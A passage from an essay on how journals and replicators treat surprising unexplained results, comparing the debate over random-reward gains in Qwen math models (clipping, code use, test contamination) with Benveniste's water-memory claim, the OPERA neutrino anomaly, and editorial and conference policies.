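In the first explanation, Shao and colleagues argued that clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies. GRPO compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, which can easily happen in training, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible.

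Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 96%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase equal to roughly half the reported gain.

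The team also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. This is good evidence that code matters, and it helps explain why model families responded so differently. Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because rewarding wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500 when the team withheld the reward from any answer containing Python.

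The evidence for the clipping explanation is weaker. Shao and colleagues saw no reliable gain without clipping, but some runs still improved a lot. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also reduced the number of weight updates eightfold, which could have weakened any effect of training.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

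That ratio doesn't settle the matter, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out. After *n* updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√*n*, while steady pushes of size 1 add up to *n*, which is larger once *n* passes 289. The repeated runs are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for the gain, at least with the prompt Chen and colleagues used, which differed from the original.

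### A test the model had seen

The second explanation is that the gains are an artefact of test contamination. The test questions were in the model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory rather than the ability the test was designed to measure.

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a test released after Qwen, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen's accuracy on the incomplete ones fell to 2%. This makes it very hard to argue that Qwen is just good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

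The team then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. They trained Qwen on 700 of these at a time and tested it on 300 others. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced little or no gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the original result. The completion test strongly supports this conclusion, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence because it changed more than the novelty of the questions. The answers were long decimals, so the team had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. Qwen's habits may also be less useful for long arithmetic than for competition problems.

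The first two explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues suggested that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

### Looking for the memorised answers

If Qwen had memorised the answers, its score of only 49.4% before training needs explaining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) looked for the reason inside the network by comparing the original Qwen model with a version trained on spurious rewards. As training on wrong answers continued, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the text as a whole became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable.

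They then selected questions that Qwen had answered wrongly before the training and correctly after it. Using activation patching, they copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original now answered correctly. Copying MLP outputs restored far more correct answers than copying attention-head outputs. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, patching restored almost nothing. Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report raising or lowering the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular MLP units.

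This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the location is less certain than it sounds, since patching earlier layers also worked well. The team also treated every question that changed from wrong to right as memorised, though some may have changed because the model switched to code or put its answer in the right format. Their own control suggests this, because the score also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not memorised, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that small gain to formatting and to abilities the model already had.

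### Whether strong models gain anyway

Chen and colleagues proposed the third explanation, that random rewards tend to help any model that is already strong on the training problems. Suppose *c* of the *G* answers to a problem are correct. They define the damage from random rewards as the amount of push that correct answers should have received but didn't. On average it is

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*.

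With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less.

The formula explains why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve. The damage is also 1.75 if only 2 answers are correct, so a very weak model should be just as safe. And *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G* is also the total push that correct answers would get from a perfect checker. Random rewards therefore destroy the entire signal on average, for every model. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain. (Chen and colleagues add a theorem about which kinds of mistake cause the damage, but this doesn't make the average signal positive either.)

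Chen and colleagues tested random rewards on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Training without clipping then broke down at around step 150, but the model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. So the effect isn't unique to Qwen, and a model with a contaminated test doesn't always show it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher also showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result can't rule out memorization as the cause.

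### A real gain with the wrong explanation

The Qwen model trained with random rewards gives more correct answers on MATH-500, and anyone can download it and check. It can't have learned to reason from those rewards, because probability theory alone shows that a reward independent of the answer can't indicate which answers are right. Ruling out this mechanism led people to look for knowledge the model already had, rather than for errors in the counts as they did with high dilutions.

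Two simple checks served much the same purpose as external blinding did for Benveniste's claim. Shao and colleagues tried other model families to see whether the gain came from the training method or from something peculiar to one model. About a month later, Wu and colleagues published a test on new problems, which kept the model from relying on remembered answers, much as coding the tubes kept the experimenters from knowing the labels. Both checks are less clean than blinding, because a new test or model changes many things at once, while coding a tube leaves its contents alone.

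Random rewards are also useful as a control. The conference page for *Spurious Rewards* recommends comparing new training methods with them, much as a high dilution needs to be compared with shaken water. For example, training on a single problem with a correct answer raised Qwen's score by 26 points, but that was less than 5 points more than the gain from random rewards.

### The dispute in late 2026

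The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 version attributes the gains to clipping and says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". By the autumn, there was evidence that neither clipping nor contamination could fully explain the effect.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested OLMo-2-7B on newly generated problems, using copies saved at different points in its training. One experiment compared a copy from the end of general training with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data. Both copies trained on the same written answers and random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, leaves out the best run.

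| Who wrote the answers | Copy trained | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The 80% is the most striking figure but the least informative, because one lucky run accounts for nearly all of the mean gain in that row. Identifying that run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the rewards were not supposed to provide. The last row is much more convincing because the gain remains large without the best run.

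This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, since the two copies learned from the same answers and rewards but improved by different amounts. It also weakens the contamination explanation, because newly generated problems can't have been in the training data word for word. But similar problems may have been in it, and the later copy had just started training on data selected for such tasks.

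Mao and colleagues say the two copies differ in "reachability", meaning how far a given kind of training can improve a model from its current state. The term describes the difference without explaining what causes it. Gupta and Joshi still regard the question as open. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so researchers could retrain the copy without the mathematical part of the later data and see whether random rewards still help.

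## How journals and replicators should treat such results

Anyone who doubted the gains from random rewards could download Qwen and repeat the training. In 1988, scientists learned about new results mostly from journals, so John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had to decide whether to publish Benveniste's result and with what warning.

### Two conditions and a warning

According to Kay, *Nature* required Benveniste to get other laboratories to confirm the result and to let the journal inspect his own laboratory. Laboratories in Israel, Italy and Canada supplied confirmations, and *Nature* published the paper on 30 June 1988, before the inspection.

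*Nature*'s demand for confirmation was reasonable but too loose. Benveniste picked the laboratories himself, and their scientists became his co-authors. The journal would have learned much more by choosing one laboratory and sending it coded tubes.

The journal attached an "editorial reservation" to the paper, warning that readers might share the referees' incredulity and that there was "no physical basis for such an activity". It added that independent investigators would observe repetitions of the experiments. Maddox explained the decision to publish in an editorial in the same issue. In *Contrary to Nature?* (The Scientist, 1988), the magazine's founder, Eugene Garfield, quotes two of his reasons. People, especially in France, had heard rumours of the work from the popular press and needed an authentic account, and scientists "with a flair for picking holes in other people's work" might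 suggest further tests. Time quotes Maddox's advice that "prudent people should, for the time being, suspend judgment".

The point about rumours is good, because rejecting the paper would not have stopped them. The hope that readers would find the flaws was only partly realistic. Sampson noticed the shifting peaks just by reading the paper, and Kay noticed that the water controls never gave a negative figure. But the omitted failures and the repeat counts that agreed too closely were recorded in the laboratory's notebooks, which readers of *Nature* could not see.

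### Inspecting before printing

Garfield thought that *Nature* had acted as an "honest broker" until it published the paper, then wrongly became a jury. He would have sent an independent and fully expert group before deciding whether to publish. If the editors still wanted to publish, they could have printed the paper and the group's report in the same issue. He suspected that *Nature* had preferred a sensation, given its press releases and the way it spread the story over several issues. Maddox told Time that he stood by his decisions to publish the paper and to send the team.

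Garfield's plan seems better. *Nature* printed the investigators' report 28 days after the paper, so waiting for it would have delayed the paper by about a month. Readers would have learned about the effect and the three failed coded runs on the same day.

Printing the two together matters because a journal can also inspect a laboratory before publication and then publish nothing. Dixon's *A Brief History Of Dubious Science* says that an earlier editor of *Nature* went to a different Paris laboratory with James Randi and a third person to examine unorthodox results, then decided not to publish. Not publishing protects the journal, but it leaves the rumours unanswered, and other scientists learn nothing from the inspection.

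Garfield also found it baffling that the 1988 team had no immunologist. Coding the tubes didn't require one, but an immunologist could have judged on the spot whether the controls in the coded runs were erratic enough to justify repeating them, which would have answered one of Benveniste's better objections. Walter Stewart was also an unwise choice because he had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, and Garfield quotes him as calling its publication "an imposition on the scientific community". An inspector who had not already judged the paper would have been harder to dismiss.

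Elie Shneour wrote that the data and their interpretation "did not deserve publication", and that Maddox, *Nature*'s editor, should have had the courage to admit his error. Shneour also complained that self-appointed inspectors had passed judgement before the scientific community had a chance to respond. These two views are hard to reconcile, because other scientists can't respond to data that no journal prints.

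Inspection can also harm the people inspected. Benveniste and Jurgens wrote that the visit turned their research into "desperate repetition". Of the 200 experiments before the visit, 24 were exploratory, compared with six afterwards, and 95% of the later experiments repeated earlier ones. But 88% of the earlier experiments weren't exploratory either, so the change was smaller than it sounds, and the claim needed repetition most. The damage to Benveniste's reputation was more serious. Science Frontiers relays a report that even Philippe Lazar, the head of INSERM, thought *Nature* had treated Benveniste badly.

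### Warnings, labels and retractions

*Nature* had printed doubtful papers with critical editorials twice before, according to Dixon. In one, the neurobiologist Georges Ungar and two colleagues reported extracting a chain of 15 amino acids, which they called scotophobin, from mice trained to choose a light chamber over a dark one. They said that untrained mice injected with it made the same choice. The other, in 1974, was about Uri Geller, who claimed psychic powers. According to Time's summary, he could predict dice throws "a million times as accurately as chance". Chance alone is right one time in six, so this presumably means that the odds against his score were about a million to one.

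Such warnings are useful if journals use them to tell readers what is missing. The 1988 reservation was fairly good in this respect because it announced a further test. The French Academy of Sciences did much worse in 1991, when it demoted Benveniste's new article to a "right of reply". It had an excuse, because an earlier issue had contained a study critical of water memory. But the label showed readers only that the Academy was embarrassed. The Academy didn't tell them that, as Poitevin recalls, Davenas alone had obtained positive results with anti-IgE.

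*Scientific Reports* gave a more useful reason in 2022, when it retracted a paper on highly diluted antibodies about 17 months after publishing it. According to Woods (2022), in *Retraction Note*, some of the methods weren't sensitive enough to give interpretable results at such concentrations, so the data could not support attributing the differences in signal to how the samples were prepared. The note does not call the effect impossible. Reviewers could have raised the same objection before publication without arguing about whether water has a memory. Kristina Woods, the paper's author, disagreed with the retraction.

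Editors can also be generous and leave the judgement to readers. Shu-Kun Lin (2012) defended his publishing company's new journal this way in *Publication of Controversial Papers in Life*, after some editorial board members resigned over papers the journal had accepted. He hoped to encourage discussion and wrote that the authors were entirely responsible for the ideas. But a journal that advertises peer review gives authors some of its credibility, and the resignations suggest that board members felt responsible too.

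### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported a result that well-tested theory ruled out about as firmly as water memory. They had measured how long neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost without interacting, took to travel 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than that.

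The OPERA team had spent months looking for a mistake. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) describes more than 15,000 neutrino events, a distance known to within 20 centimetres, and a flight time measured to better than 10 nanoseconds. Light covers 20 centimetres in 0.7 nanoseconds, so a distance error that small could not explain the result. The team presented the measurement at a public seminar and asked other physicists to examine it. Their spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, declined to "attempt physics interpretations".

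In November they repeated the measurement with pulses three nanoseconds long, which let them match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. About 20 neutrinos again arrived early. This removed one possible error, but the test still used the same clock system. In February 2012 the team reported two possible faults in that system. A problem with an oscillator might have made the flight time look too long, so correcting it would make the anomaly larger. A badly connected optical fibre might have made the time look too short.

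ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, had its own timing equipment. In March it reported seven neutrinos travelling at a speed consistent with that of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000, because averaging over more events doesn't remove a delay that affects them all equally. By June, results from four experiments, including OPERA, indicated that neutrinos don't travel faster than light, and CERN attributed the original result to the fibre-optic timing system.

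Ereditato's team reported a discrepancy and left the explanation open, whereas Benveniste's paper suggested that water could act as a template for the antibody. Ereditato's team also published a possible fault that would have made their anomaly larger, which suggests that they weren't looking only for errors that would explain it away. Competing groups started checking the neutrino result almost at once and finished in less than nine months, even though the work required a particle accelerator. The first independent attempts to repeat the basophil experiment appeared in 1992 and 1993, four and five years after the paper, although the experiment needed only blood, glassware and a microscope.

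### Results that no editor has seen

A 1989 column, *Things We Haven't Seen*, complained that scientists were using press releases as a new way around peer review. Bypassing peer review is now normal in AI research, and many interpretability results first appear as preprints or on a company's own website. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its interpretability research on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. Nobody outside the company can attach a reservation to such a paper or make publication depend on an inspection. But other researchers see the result months earlier and, if the model is open, can start testing it the same day.

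Without an editor, readers depend on authors to say what their evidence can't establish. In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of how often authors do this. One coder read ten well-known interpretability papers, and none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about how interpretability methods fail.

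Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The ten papers are better evidence, since the coder searched their main text, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so they can't show how common the omission is. Even if the ten had been drawn at random, finding no such section in them would be consistent with up to 26% of all papers having one.

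The coders also disagreed a lot. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, when chance alone would produce about 42%. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. The cause may equally be that the categories were vague or that abstracts contain too little information.

By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders used a score in place of the assumptions, while two of the seven on activation patching did. This difference deserves a follow-up. Researchers had already published well-known examples of misleading patches, which may have made later authors more careful.

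Lin and Liu's proposed rule, which requires a numbered list of assumptions and at least one test, copies a practice from economics. Economists who claim that a policy caused something normally state the assumptions under which their data would show it. They still argue about the assumptions, but stating them makes clear what the disagreement is about. Lin and Liu want the large machine-learning conferences to add the rule to their submission checklists. It would apply only to papers that make causal claims, so a team that just wants a useful tool could avoid it by describing the tool without making such claims.

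### What the conferences require now

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has no such rule in its reviewing guidelines. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, reviewers should check whether claims are "well supported", for example by theory or experiments, but no guideline specifies what evidence a causal claim needs. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires a checklist and enough information for others to reproduce the results. It encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it.

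Other conferences are similar. ICLR requires a paper to convincingly demonstrate new knowledge, which can be purely empirical, but doesn't require record scores. IJCAI doesn't let reviewers use missing code, data or full proofs as a key reason for rejection. All these conferences can therefore accept a paper that reports an unexplained effect, which is reasonable. But they can just as easily accept a paper with an untested explanation if its reviewers don't object, which is a weakness.

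Failed experiments have to meet a higher standard. In 2026 NeurIPS had a category for negative results, but it required more than an observation "that some experiment did not turn out as expected". Authors had to analyse the failure more deeply, and the result had to be surprising. Hirst and colleagues, who found no high-dilution effect but some variation they couldn't explain, might have struggled to meet this standard.

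They would have fitted better into a track for replications. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018, and MLRC's *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* (2025) still required papers to be accepted first by the journal TMLR. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the challenge would become an official track at that year's conference, the first time a major machine-learning conference had given it a dedicated place. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes this as an experiment. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, which covers the smaller field of search engines and similar systems, has two especially sensible rules: the reproduction doesn't have to succeed, and the original authors can't submit it. Under the second rule, Benveniste's 1991 article would not have counted as a replication.

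### *Nature* and the owls

In April 2026 *Nature* again published a striking effect without a known mechanism, in the paper on subliminal learning. This time the journal ran an explanatory commentary alongside it, and the press release on Nature Asia stated that the mechanism was unclear. The release also noted that the tested traits, such as favourite animals, were simple, and that more complex ones needed further research.

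*Nature* had good reasons to be more relaxed than in 1988. The paper had been public for nine months, the code was available, and at least one outsider had already reproduced the owl result. No established theory ruled the effect out, and the theorem gave a reason to expect something like it. It made more sense for the reviewers to examine how general the effect was. Later studies found that it varied greatly between animals, models and training settings, so a test on randomly chosen animals in several open models would have been more informative than any inspection of the laboratory.

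### Four policies and their costs

Editors could adopt several policies for effects that nobody can explain.

| Policy | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse papers without a mechanism | Keeps out most claims like water memory | Would also have kept out handwashing, and rewards authors for inventing a mechanism |
| Publish the effect but not the explanation | Other researchers can start testing at once | Readers and newspapers supply an explanation themselves |
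| Require a causal test | Catches mechanisms that the network doesn't use | Expensive for large models, and outsiders can't do it on closed ones |
| Register the test in advance | Prevents authors from choosing the analysis after seeing the result | Slow, and nobody can register a surprise |

Refusing papers that don't propose a mechanism is the worst policy. It treats an effect as impossible because its cause is unknown, and a plausible mechanism is easy to invent. Benveniste's paper, for example, would have been better without the mechanism it proposed.

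Publishing only the effect is usually right, but authors can't fully control how readers interpret it. Olsson and colleagues were careful in their claims about induction heads in large models, but many researchers still took their proposal as established. Editors can at least keep an untested cause out of the title and abstract, because many people read nothing else.

Journals can fairly require a causal test when a paper makes a causal claim about an open model. Requiring one before publishing an unexplained effect would only cause delay. Authors might also run the easiest ablation and consider the requirement met, so reviewers should ask them to ablate random components for comparison.

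In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan of an experiment and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. If a team can choose among five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Registration removes this large source of false positives by making the team commit to one analysis in advance. It can't help with an error built into the plan, such as OPERA's fibre, and it suits replications much better than discoveries, because a replicator already knows what to look for.

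It is probably best to publish surprising effects quickly and in modest words, demand causal tests for causal claims, and register the replications.

### A procedure for editors and replicators

The details of how to treat such a result should depend on whether its mechanism is unknown, untested or excluded. In each case, the replicator should start with the easiest test that could make the effect disappear, because if it does disappear, the harder tests are unnecessary.

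| Mechanism | What the authors may claim | What to test first | Who holds the codes or fresh data | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The effect, in the conditions they tested | A control that lacks only the supposed cause, or a correctly measured baseline | An outsider who draws the test cases at random | When a registered test rules out any effect large enough to matter |
| Untested | The effect, with the mechanism as a hypothesis | Removal of the proposed part, compared with random parts | Someone who took no part in choosing the components | When removing the part and its likely backups does no more damage than removing random parts |
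| Excluded | An unexplained discrepancy in a measurement | Coded samples, or a second instrument | An outsider, with no copy in the laboratory | After one adequate coded failure, unless the claimants name a new condition in advance |

When the mechanism is unknown, the choice of test cases matters as much as the control. Suppose that subliminal learning works for only a quarter of animals. A team could make it look universal by reporting only its best four animals, and another could easily find nothing by trying three others. If an outsider draws 11 animals at random, the chance of missing the effect entirely is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. A random draw also lets replicators estimate how often the effect occurs, which they can't do from animals the original team selected. For random rewards, the equivalent is a set of problems written after the model's release and withheld from the people doing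 the training. Once two unconnected groups have confirmed an effect this way, further repetition adds little, and researchers should look for the cause.

Researchers can usually test a proposed mechanism in an open network themselves before they publish, and the replicator should then repeat the test on new prompts. A company with a closed model can let an outsider write the test program, choose the components and trials at random, and score the output, while the weights stay on the company's computers. If the company refuses, the mechanism remains a hypothesis, even if the rest of the paper is good.

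When established science rules out any mechanism for an effect, the effect needs the strictest test, but the test need not be large. Benveniste's laboratory could have used an unblinded run to find a dilution that was active on that day's blood. An outsider could then have divided the contents of the active tube among ten vials, divided shaken plain water among ten more, and coded all 20. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten vials out of 20, so the laboratory would have been very unlikely to pick the right ten by luck. Even so, a perfect score would raise a one-in-a-million prior probability that the effect was real to only about 16%, before allowing for leaked codes or contamination. A contaminant in the active tube would be in all ten vials filled from it. After a success, the test should therefore be repeated with fresh dilutions, a new code from a second team, and a different way of measuring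 degranulation before anyone needed to consider theories about water.

A failed replication must also be an adequate test. Benveniste suggested that his effect might appear only a quarter of the time, and three coded runs can't exclude that. Eleven failed runs could, by the same calculation as for the animals, provided that ordinary anti-IgE still worked in each run. After 11 such failures, *Nature* could reasonably have closed the matter. Benveniste could still have reopened it by predicting, before the next code was sealed, a donor, an operator and a dilution that would succeed.
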